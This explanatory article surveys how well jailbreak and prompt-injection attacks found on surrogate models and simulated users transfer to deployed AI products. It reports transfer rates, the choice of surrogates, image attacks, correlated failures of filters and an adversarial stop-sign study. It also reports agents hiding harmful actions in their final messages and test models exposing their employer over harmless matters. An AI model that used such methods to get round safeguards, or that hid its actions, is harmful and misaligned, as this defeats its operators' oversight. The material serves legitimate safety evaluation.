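# Whether attacks found with simulated users and surrogate models work on deployed systems

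## What changes between a test and a deployed system

Companies that build products on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to make those products misbehave so that they can find failures before the public does. This is called red-teaming. A tester might pose as a customer who wants help with a crime, or plant instructions in a document that an AI assistant will later open. The tester has found a failure if the model then does something its developer has forbidden.

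Human testers still do some attack testing, but much of it is now automated, with a language model or a script acting as a simulated user. The target is often a stand-in too, either the bare model without the product around it or a surrogate model. Testers attack a surrogate in place of the real target because its weights (the numbers that make up the model) are publicly available or because it is cheap to query. The deployed system is the whole product that real users interact with: the model plus its standing instructions, filters, tools, monitoring and updates. An attack transfers if it works on the stand-in and then works, unchanged, on the deployed system. How often attacks transfer determines how much a developer or a regulator can learn from this testing.

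### One test, step by step

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, released a free testing tool called Petri in October 2025 and later handed it to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. Petri is a good example because other automated tests have similar parts.

A test begins with a seed instruction, a plain-English description of the situation to create. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, lists more than 170 ready-made instructions. In one set of tests that Anthropic describes, the target (the model under test) worked as an agent, a model that takes actions with tools, inside a fictional company. Its task was routine, such as summarising documents for the next day's meeting, but evidence of wrongdoing was buried in the files.

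Another model, the auditor, uses the seed to write the target's opening instructions, make up the tools and files, and send the first message in the voice of a user. When the target tries to search a folder or send an email, the auditor writes a plausible result, because no folder or mail server exists. This goes on for many turns, and the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. Afterwards a judge, here also a model, scores the transcript on scales such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers use the scores to find the worst transcripts and read them. In the office tests, some targets tried to expose their employer even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

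Attack tests run the same loop with a more hostile script. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of automated red-teaming services, names the parts of such a test. The attack objective is the violation the tester wants to cause. The attack surface is wherever the attacker can get text in, such as the chat box or a page the agent will read. The payload is the text itself. The tester makes hundreds of attempts, and the attack success rate is the share the judge scores as successes.

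Models can fill every role in a test, and the same model can fill several. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), a test of personal assistants with access to many online services, Claude Opus 4.8 devised the attacks, generated the replies of 914 simulated tools in 30 simulated services, and was one of the four targets. The two judges were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also a target.

### Why developers simulate

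The simplest reason is that the developer has to decide whether to release a system before there is a deployed version to observe.

Automated testing also takes less human labour. Anthropic says that a researcher using Petri can try out an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on effort, and that there are now more behaviours worth checking than people can test by hand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of the model the company released in September 2026, describes about 4,100 automated sessions, each of which could contain dozens of conversations. By comparison, one outside firm's human testers spent roughly 74 hours attacking the same model's safeguards against hacking.

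Realistic tests can also hurt people. Anthropic's test suite includes long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and nobody would test an unreleased model on people in crisis to see whether it harms them. Agents raise a similar problem because their actions have effects outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls re-running agents with real tool access "potentially dangerous", and OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools instead.

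Real conversations could make a test more lifelike, but they belong to the people who had them, which limits their use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used only traffic from users who allow their data to improve models, and removed identifying details first. They left out temporary chats, business customers and, for technical reasons, any conversation with a file attached. A test built from real conversations can therefore still miss some of the ways people use the deployed system.

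### What differs in deployment

The model tested may differ from the one that answers users. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's models may receive different versions, with or without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. After release, a product may pass some prompts to a model other than the one it is named after. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had classifiers (small filtering models) that screened each prompt and sent risky ones to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the product refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the app sent flagged requests to the weaker model, while the programming interface (API) blocked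 them by default.

The rest of the product can matter as much as the model. Anthropic sent the same kinds of harmful request to Claude Fable 5.1 in two settings. On the bare API, with no instructions from the developer, 94.67% of responses were harmless. On the consumer site claude.ai, with a near-final version of its system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), 99.53% were. The system prompt cut harmful responses about elevenfold, from about 5.3% to about 0.5%. The claude.ai figure doesn't include the effect of the live product's real-time and after-the-fact monitoring. In Petri, the auditor normally writes the system prompt itself, though Anthropic has since described an add-on that runs tests with a model's real system prompt.

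Extra layers usually make a product safer than the model inside it, but not always. When Anthropic also ran its audit with the filters and fallback models switched on, several scores got slightly worse. The fallback models answered some requests that the main model would have refused.

Users also differ between tests and deployment. For Anthropic's longer test conversations, its policy experts specify a synthetic user's persona, objectives and tactics, and an older Claude model writes messages to match. These synthetic users always have an objective, usually a harmful one, whereas most real users mean no harm. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that broke Anthropic's election rules in about 0.002% of them, or roughly five conversations. Simulated people can also be a poor test of persuasion. When Anthropic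 tested how well a model could run a political influence campaign, it called the result inconclusive, partly because the people the model tried to persuade were simulated.

By surroundings I mean everything else that the model can see or touch, such as files, websites and other people's software.

Test environments are less detailed than real ones, so a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, scored how hard it was to tell Petri's coding transcripts from real ones. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the score from 4.6% to 32.8%.

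The last difference is scoring. A judge usually reads a transcript, whereas the harm on a live product depends on what actually happened, such as whether money moved or a private file got out. Anthropic deliberately grades answers to harmful requests strictly, and many of the answers it marked as failures on the bare API actively discouraged drug use but included too much procedural detail. For its hacking tests, it uses a firmer standard, an automated check that the attacker reached a concrete goal on an isolated computer. The two methods could give very different success rates for the same attacks, which is why *GreyZone* calls for an explicit account of what counts as success and what evidence supports it.

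### False alarms and missed failures

These differences can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm is a failure that appears in the test but not on the deployed system, perhaps because a filter stops the attack. A missed failure occurs on the deployed system but did not appear in the test, perhaps because a fallback model answers a request that the tested model refused.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks on a stand-in and then runs all of them again on the product.

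| | Succeeds on the product | Fails on the product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in the test | 30 | 70 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Fails in the test | 45 (missed failures) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The attack success rate is 10% in the test and 7.5% on the product. These rates are close only because two kinds of error nearly cancel. Of the test's 100 findings, 70 are false alarms, and the test missed 45 (60%) of the 75 attacks that work on the product.

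Counting how often the test and the product agree doesn't help much either. They agree on 885 of 1,000 attacks, but someone who ran no test and predicted that every attack would fail on the product would be right 925 times.

The test still helps predict which attacks will work on the product. An attack that succeeded in the test has a 30% chance of working on the product, six times the 5% chance for an attack that failed. Some of the disagreement between the test and the product may also be chance, since a language model can answer the same message differently from one run to the next. Running the attacks twice on the product would also produce some mismatches.

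Testers are tempted to skip the bottom row, the attacks that failed in the test. If they try only the 100 successful attacks on the product, they will find the 70 false alarms but not the 45 failures that the test missed.

Engineers who test automated vehicles have faced this problem for longer. Showing by road trials alone that a self-driving car kills no more people than human drivers do would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and the trials would expose other road users to the failures the engineers are looking for. So they use simulations, and they call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the reality gap. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) describe the same two errors. A simulator that is easier than the real road gives engineers false confidence, and one with its own faults makes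 them look for defects the car doesn't have. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues also point out that tests are rarely all real or all simulated. A real car can drive among virtual traffic, much as a real model can talk to a simulated user.

### Four uses of test evidence

How much the gap matters depends on what the result is used for. The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguishes four uses: discovering failures, comparing versions, deciding pass or fail, and estimating risk in operation.

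Discovering unknown failures requires the least realism from a test, because one genuine case is enough. Only the individual case has to match reality, and someone can check it on the product. In the table, 100 findings lead to 30 real faults, which is a good result if checking each finding takes little effort. Anthropic has searched simulated deployments for this purpose, reading the transcripts by hand and giving only rough estimates of how often each behaviour occurs. A search that finds nothing proves little, because a test can miss many failures.

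The ranking of two models can change between a test and a deployed system. A developer can still compare models using inaccurate scores if the scores are wrong by about the same amount for both. Anthropic says that its audit scores are "valuable primarily for comparing models", because the absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios. But on the bare API, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses less often than Claude Opus 5 (94.67% against 96.34%), while on claude.ai it gave them more often (99.53% against 98.54%). A developer who compared only the bare models would have picked the wrong one for claude.ai, at least on this measure.

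For a pass-or-fail decision, the measured attack success rate must be accurate near the limit. If the rule allowed a rate of at most 8%, the product in the table would pass at 7.5% while its stand-in failed at 10%. An error of the same size far from the limit would not change the verdict. A developer who worries more about releasing a faulty product than about delaying a sound one can set a stricter limit, but more sound products will then fail the test.

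Estimating how often harm will occur requires the most information. It requires a roughly correct success rate from the test, and also the exposure, meaning how often the situation arises in real use. By design, attack tests do not measure exposure.

Williams and colleagues describe ordinary pre-release tests as drawing on a "deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", chosen because they are likely to cause failures. Such tests can find rare dangers but can't show how common they are. With the table's 7.5%, harm occurs in 1.5 conversations per million if 2 in 100,000 contain an attack, but in 150 per million if 2 in 1,000 do. Measuring how often attacks occur requires observing what real users do.

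## Attacks developed on a surrogate model and tried on another model

Researchers have probably measured the effect of changing the model more often than any other difference between a test and a deployed system, because they need only an ordinary paid account to do it. They develop an attack on a surrogate (the source), usually a model whose weights anyone can download, and then send the same text to another model (the target). Most of these attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse.

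### Why an attack might carry over

Models from different companies are trained on much the same text. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that networks trained on similar data for similar goals turn inputs into outputs in similar ways, so an input that makes one fail will often make another fail. If two models gave the same output for every input, every text attack on one would work on the other, even if their internals differed.

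Their safety training may overlap too. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) found that its attacks transferred easily between open models, and attributes this to shared fine-tuning data and safety training methods. Companies also reuse their methods from one release to the next. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a public competition to attack AI agents, in which models from the same provider, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

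An attack may also work on both models because they represent prompts similarly. A model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers, called internal representations, and uses them to produce its response. If both models represent the same prompts as similar to each other, a wording that keeps one model from recognizing a harmful request may do the same with the other.

### What a transfer rate counts

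The transfer rate is the share of attacks developed on the source that succeed, unchanged, on the target. Researchers calculate it as a share of all the attacks they tried (the unconditional rate) or of only those that succeeded on the source (the conditional rate). If the 1,000-attack test in the earlier table had used a surrogate, the unconditional rate would be 7.5% (75 of 1,000) and the conditional rate 30% (30 of 100). A developer deciding how seriously to take a finding needs the conditional rate.

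Papers report both kinds of rate under the same name. *ICON* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, replays only prompts that worked on the source model, and reports 95.9% transfer from Claude 4.5 to GPT-4o and 67.9% from GPT-4o to Qwen-Max. *TAO-Attack* (2026) tunes one string of text on a small open model, Vicuna-7B, and adds it to a whole set of harmful requests, so its 82% rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo is unconditional. These figures therefore don't show which attack transfers better.

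A transfer rate also needs a baseline, because some models answer harmful requests without any attack. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) sent one benchmark's harmful requests to five open models with no attack, and the models complied 41% of the time on average. A 50% transfer rate on those models would mostly reflect weak safeguards.

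### Predicting transfer from strength and similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried to predict which attacks would transfer. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. For the attacks, they used an existing set of 10,329 prompts, which combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests.

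Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). An attack's strength is the mean of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of the ten. An attack that produces nine refusals and one complete answer therefore has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1, so a tester who takes one reply per attack can easily mistake an unlucky reply for a failure to transfer.

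To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues fed 10,000 harmless instructions to each model. For each instruction, they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly, and paired the instruction with each of these neighbours. The similarity score is the number of pairs found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction, they have 150 distinct neighbours per instruction between them, so the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Because the instructions are harmless, the score doesn't depend on how either model refuses.

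They then measured how well an attack's strength on the source predicted whether it would succeed on the target. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. No pair of highly similar models scored badly. Scores for dissimilar pairs varied a lot, and some were high. Similarity and score were much more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

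This score measures only whether the source ranks the attacks correctly. It could be perfect even if only one attack in a thousand worked on the target, as long as that attack was the strongest on the source. So the score helps a tester choose which attacks to try first on a product, but not estimate how many will work.

Angell and colleagues also raised the similarity deliberately. They trained the source to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the source's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. Training Qwen-2.5 14B on answers from Gemma-2 27B raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. Attacks, including new ones developed on the retrained source, then transferred better in all three model pairs they tried.

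This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. But it comes from three pairs of models, with one round of training each and one type of new attack. Transfer also didn't rise in step with similarity during the training, perhaps because the researchers measured similarity at only one layer of each model.

### Why tuned attacks lose their effect

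In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that work on the source model but fail on the target model. They deleted each part of a prompt and recorded how the model's prediction changed, to estimate that part's effect on the model's interpretation of the user's intent.

In a worked example, a program tuned a string of text on Llama-2-7B-Chat and added it to a harmful request. On that model, the string carried 63% of the weight, and the words that revealed the request's purpose carried little. On the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the string carried only 35%, the revealing words regained influence, and the model refused. The weight of an attack written in ordinary language also fell, from 67% to 43%.

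Lin and colleagues blame overfitting: the tuning exploited details of one model's weights that other models don't share. The string was fragile even on the source model, where reordering its parts cut its share from 63% to 40%. We can't tell from one example how common this is, but the source and target were two sizes of the same Llama release, so you might expect transfer to be easy.

A later study, *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that making an attack stronger on the surrogate model can make it transfer less well. It tuned attacks on Qwen2.5-14B in two ways. One version looked for attacks that worked as reliably as possible, and the other looked for prompts where small changes tended to flip the model between refusing and complying. The reliable attacks generally did better on Qwen2.5-14B, but the sensitive ones transferred better to every target. On Claude Sonnet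 4.5, for instance, the sensitive attacks succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the reliable ones.

I don't think this has to contradict Angell and colleagues' finding. They compared attacks within one ready-made set, whereas Wu and colleagues compared two ways of tuning attacks to a particular model. An attack's strength may not transfer if it comes from fitting one model's quirks, as Lin and colleagues' account would suggest. Wu and colleagues did not test what caused their result.

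### Attacks hidden in images

The best-known failure to transfer involves vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tuned images to make these models answer harmful requests, and tested them on more than 40 open models. Every image tuned on a single model worked on that model and no other. An image tuned on eight models at once worked on all eight but still failed on the rest.

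The attack transferred only partially, and only between near-copies of a model. When the target had the same starting weights as the source plus some extra training data, the image raised the judge's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. Further training weakened the effect. After two more passes through the same data, the source itself scored about 40% with the image and about 30% without it. If other attacks behave this way, a finding about one version of a model may no longer hold after the developer updates it.

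Gupta and colleagues, including Schaeffer, later proposed an explanation. An attack can change a model's input or the representation the model computes from it. They write a simple model's output as w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation of input x and w is the weights applied to it. A second model can compute exactly the same function with its representation and weights rotated in the same way. Any change to x then affects both models' outputs equally.

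But if the attacker adds δ directly to the representation, the first model's output shifts by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation. If the rotation is random, the second shift is as likely to help the model as to harm it, and it is usually tiny. For the best attack on the first model, the second shift is on average about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the first, where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3 8B, this is about 1.2%.

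Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts more like a change to the representation, since many vision-language models convert a picture into numbers and pass those to a language model built for text. Their experiments fit this argument: tuned text transferred among 16 vision-language models, although a single attack's success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target. Attacks seemed to work better on targets built on the same language model as the source model.

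Cui and colleagues then developed an image attack that transferred. They tuned the image on a single model, Qwen2-VL-7B, while preventing the attack from relying on exact pixel values. On five other open models, it succeeded 71% of the time, against the 41% baseline. On a second benchmark, it raised the success rate from 6% without an attack to 52%. On three small closed models, it succeeded 32% of the time, against 20% with no attack, in a test that left out the most harmful requests. Two older image attacks did worse than no attack on those closed models, succeeding 11% and 15% of the time.

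The successful images had developed patterns resembling text. Cui and colleagues suggest that many models recognise such patterns because they have all learned to read text in images. That would fit Gupta and colleagues' explanation, since an image that a model can read is closer to ordinary input.

### From open models to closed ones

Several 2026 studies measured how well attacks transfer from open models to closed ones that outsiders can reach only through an API. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) took 40 scripted conversations that had scored 5 out of 5 for harm on gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, and replayed them unchanged on five closed models. On this scale, 0 means a full refusal or a safe answer, and 4 means a nearly complete set of harmful instructions.

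| Target | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 | Scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 4 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25 of 40 |

The paper's headline figures are in the first column of results. But all of these attacks had scored 5 on the source model, and no more than 27.5% of them scored 5 on any target model. The attacks often still worked on the new model, but less completely.

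The sample is small, at 40 attacks. Treating the attacks as independent gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 55% to 82% for GPT-5, so the difference between those two is unlikely to be due to chance. The two Claude models differ by only one attack. Another weakness is that gpt-oss-120B was both the source model and the judge.

Wu and colleagues' attacks from Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged over the attacks' two versions. The rates on the open models in the same comparison ranged from 41% to 61%. Filters in front of the closed models may explain part of that difference, but the study did not separate their effect from the models' own resistance. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the hardest target in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, but attacks on it succeeded 52.4% of the time. Claude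 models were the most resistant in all three studies, yet the success rates against them ranged from 15% to 52%, so the rate for one attack is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

### Transfer has a direction

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also replayed attacks among four open models. The table gives the share that scored 4 or 5.

| Source | On Qwen3-8B | On gpt-oss-20B | On Llama 3.1 70B | On gpt-oss-120B |
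|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

Attacks developed on gpt-oss-120B worked on Qwen3-8B 70% of the time, and attacks in the other direction worked 2% of the time. A model's resistance to attack seems to matter more than its size. Llama 3.1 70B is more than three times as large as gpt-oss-20B, but attacks developed on it hardly ever worked on the smaller model. An attack that beats a well-defended model can't depend on a flaw found only in poorly defended models.

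*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same tendency in a much larger set of human-written attacks. Nearly 2,000 competitors made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and the attacks that beat the more robust models generally worked on the less robust ones too. Similarity alone can't explain this pattern, because it is the same in both directions of transfer between two models. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions in their main comparison, which hides any difference between them.

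A weak surrogate can give a tester many false alarms, which are attacks that work on the surrogate but fail on the target model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which attackers hid instructions in emails, web pages and code that an agent would read. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed models. They chose these attacks because they had failed elsewhere, so the set shows that false alarms can be numerous but doesn't give a transfer rate.

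*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether attacks on large models also work on small ones. If they do, defenders may be able to use a small model as an early warning.

### Strings, persuasion and conversations

Much of this research goes back to a 2023 attack that added a machine-tuned string, usually gibberish, to the end of a harmful request. According to Gupta and colleagues, its inventors tuned the string on open models and used it to jailbreak the closed models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's chatbot. The demonstration was important, but those models are long out of date. Even *TAO-Attack*, which improved the string, did well only on GPT-3.5 Turbo and had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

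*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven attack methods on two closed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It reuses only prompts that had succeeded on the surrogate model, Qwen3-8B, so its success rates are the share of those prompts that also worked on the closed models.

| Type of attack | On o4-mini | On Gemini 2.5 Flash |
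|---|---|---|
| Machine-tuned string (one method) | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Readable prompts, written or reworded by software (three methods) | 16.0–23.3% | 14.7–27.3% |
| Attacks designed for reasoning models (three methods) | 43.3–64.0% | 44.7–71.3% |

The highest figures are for the paper's own method, which researchers have an incentive to tune more carefully than its rivals. But the string did so much worse than everything else that uneven tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Overfitting is a likely reason, because a tuned string may depend on the details of one model, while a readable argument works through its meaning, which every capable model has learned to follow. *ICON* similarly argues that its multi-turn attacks exploit a deference to authority that many models share.

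Conversations can be even more effective. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues presented the same content to four open models in different formats. On average, the final request alone got the maximum harm score 9% of the time, the whole conversation pasted into a single message got it 29% of the time, and the conversation presented as a dialogue got it 90% of the time. The comparison favours the dialogue format because the content came from a search for dialogues that worked. The dialogue also included scripted assistant turns, which an API lets the caller supply but an ordinary chat window usually doesn't.

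These were tests on the open models themselves, so they don't show that conversations also transfer better. Transfer rates for multi-turn attacks range from 2% to 96%, and they were measured with different sources, targets and judges than the rates in the table above.

### Choosing a surrogate

Since attacks transfer better from robust models to weak ones than the reverse, a tester should generally choose the best-defended surrogate their resources allow. Finding attacks on it will take more attempts. In Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' search, ten attempts per request produced a score of 4 or 5 on all 50 requests with Qwen3-8B, but on only 40% of them with gpt-oss-120B. Starting with the weaker model may not save work overall, though, because at a 2% transfer rate a tester would have to check about 50 attacks from Qwen3-8B to find one that works on gpt-oss-120B.

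Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. Attacks generally transferred better from a larger surrogate. They transferred less well from LLaVA-1.6, whose safeguards were so weak that it complied with 80% of one benchmark's harmful requests without any attack. Tuning an attack on a surrogate that rarely refuses provides little information about how to get past refusals.

A tester might also pick a surrogate from the same family as the target, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Models from one provider shared weaknesses in the agent competition. However, the attacks Wu and colleagues developed on Qwen2.5-14B did about as well on Llama 3.1 8B (41.2%) as on the 7B Qwen2.5 model (41.9%), and slightly better on Mistral 7B (44.4%). It would be safer to measure how similar the surrogate and target are than to assume it from their names. Angell and colleagues' retraining method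 can increase that similarity using only the target's answers to harmless questions.

### When an attack fails to transfer

A failed transfer shows that a particular text did not work on a particular version of the target in the tries the tester made. This is useful evidence about people who paste in jailbreaks from the internet, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who reads the refusal, changes the attack and tries again.

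A model can resist most transferred attacks and still be vulnerable to attacks adapted to it. Attacks from the other three open models worked on gpt-oss-120B between 2% and 24% of the time, and nearly all of those from Qwen3-8B failed. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues ran their search on gpt-oss-120B itself, with up to 100 attempts per request, it found an attack that scored 4 or 5 for 90% of the requests. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first two count attacks and the last counts requests. They also cite a separate study in which attacks tuned directly on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least 90% of the time, compared with 70% for their own replayed conversations.

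Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have also easily beaten defences that had reported an attack success rate of 0%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) is about such attacks. Image jailbreaks failed to transfer across dozens of models in 2024, but by early 2026 Cui and colleagues had a method that worked. The 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 may likewise understate what an adaptive attack could achieve, because it comes from 40 conversations developed against an OpenAI model, and the researchers did not revise any of them after Claude refused.

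## From a vulnerable model to a vulnerable product

An attack that works on a model through its API may fail on the finished product, because the product puts safeguards around the model. It may also do more damage if the product is an agent, which might send money or delete files where a chatbot would only write something it shouldn't. Agents also read emails, web pages and code written by strangers, and attackers can hide instructions in that material, which is called indirect prompt injection.

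### The layers of a product

The operator, the company that builds the product, writes the model's standing instructions. Those on claude.ai cut harmful responses elevenfold, so a test without them produces false alarms. But instructions also add rules that the model can break. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* analyses a competition in which one agent was a medical clerk that had to keep patients' records private, and another sold insulin and was not allowed to charge more than $35 a vial. A model tested without its instructions has no such rules to break, so the test misses these failures.

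Input and output filters stop some attacks that would have worked on the model, so testing without them mostly produces false alarms. It can also miss a working attack when a filter sends a request to a weaker model, which may then answer it.

Tool permissions limit what a fooled agent can do. The medical clerk's tool would fetch any patient's record, and the only safeguard was a sentence in the agent's instructions. If a product's database checked whether the user was allowed to see the record, the same attack would be a false alarm, because fooling the agent would not expose the record.

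Other products ask the user to approve risky actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how many harmful ones get through. But Anthropic also reports "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention. A tester who assumes that users check every request will miss failures.

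Tests that each start with a blank conversation can miss failures that depend on memory. For example, a product that keeps notes could store an attacker's instruction and act on it days later. Memory can also protect a system if it stored correct information before the attack began. In the sign-reading systems of commercial cars, discussed below, memory can help one kind of attack and hinder another.

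Account limits matter for attacks that need many tries. If each try has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 92% chance of at least one success in 500 tries but only a 10% chance in 20. A tester with unlimited tries will therefore find attacks that few real users could complete. Limits give less protection against attacks already perfected elsewhere. When the competition's organisers replayed a selection of its successful attacks, one try produced violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten tries produced them in nearly all scenarios for most models. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page may not need an account, because the victim's agent opens the page.

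Monitoring after the fact can't prevent the first theft, but it may prevent later ones, so tests that ignore it exaggerate how long an attack will keep working. Tests can also miss failures if they assume that the monitor sees everything. In a later competition, Dziemian and colleagues generally counted an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message hid what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives its published success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's published rate was 0.5%, but it hid only 24% of its harmful actions, so it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. A company that cares about all harmful actions, hidden or not, should use the 2% figure.

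Companies also update products without announcing it, which can produce either error. Dziemian and colleagues replayed one set of attacks on two generations of Google's model, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Many findings about the older model would be false alarms for a product that had switched to the newer one. An update can also remove a safeguard. In Claude Code's Auto Mode, a safety classifier replaces the user's approval. According to security researcher wunderwuzzi's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), this mode became the default in mid-August 2026. Tests of the old default would have missed any failure that the user's approval had been preventing.

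### Why failure rates don't multiply

A filter's miss rate can be multiplied by the model's failure rate only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attack that beats the filter is no more likely than any other to beat the model. In that case, if the filter misses 10% of attacks and the model falls for 10%, 1% get through.

Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 attacks use a disguise, and that each layer fails on 82% of the disguised attacks and 2% of the other 900.

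| | Ordinary attacks (900) | Disguised attacks (100) | All attacks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the filter | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Beat the model | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Beat both | 0.4 | 67.2 | 67.6 |

Each layer still fails 10% of the time, but 6.8% of attacks get through both, nearly seven times the 1% you get by multiplying the two failure rates. In general, two layers that each fail 10% of the time both fail with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures (0.64 here). A third layer with the same weakness would lower the rate only to 5.5%, compared with 0.1% if you multiply the three failure rates. An attacker who discovers the disguise will use only that, and will succeed 67% of the time against two layers and 55% against three.

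Agents seem to share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Many filters are also language models, so they probably share some of these weaknesses. A check that doesn't rely on a language model, such as confirming that a payment is going to an approved account, is more likely to stop the attacks that language models miss.

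One participant wrote all 63 of those attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated. A filter that blocks a thousand such attacks may therefore have been tested against only one. Zorz also reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

### Fooling the detector without fooling the car

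Security researchers who study driving have measured how much a component's failure affects the whole system. Many of them attack the object detector, the model that finds signs and people in camera images, and report how often it misses the object. But a car uses more than one video frame to decide whether to brake.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published attacks that hide a stop sign from a detector by putting a printed pattern on the sign. They tested five pairings of an attack with a detector. They filmed the printed signs beside a real road, from 45 metres away to 4, and measured how often the detector missed the sign in each of nine distance bands. Then they ran a simulated car towards a stop sign and deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates. The simulated car also had a tracker,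 which remembers objects from one frame to the next, and software for planning, steering and braking.

On average, the attacks hid the stop sign about 45% of the time, but the car never ran it in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The attacks worked at distances that did not affect whether the car stopped. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack often hid the sign when the car was farther away, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

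Some of the attacks were close to working, so the detector scores weren't simply false alarms. Wang and colleagues redesigned three of the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking. The redesigned attacks hid the sign about 74% of the time, up from about 55%, and the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs, up from zero.

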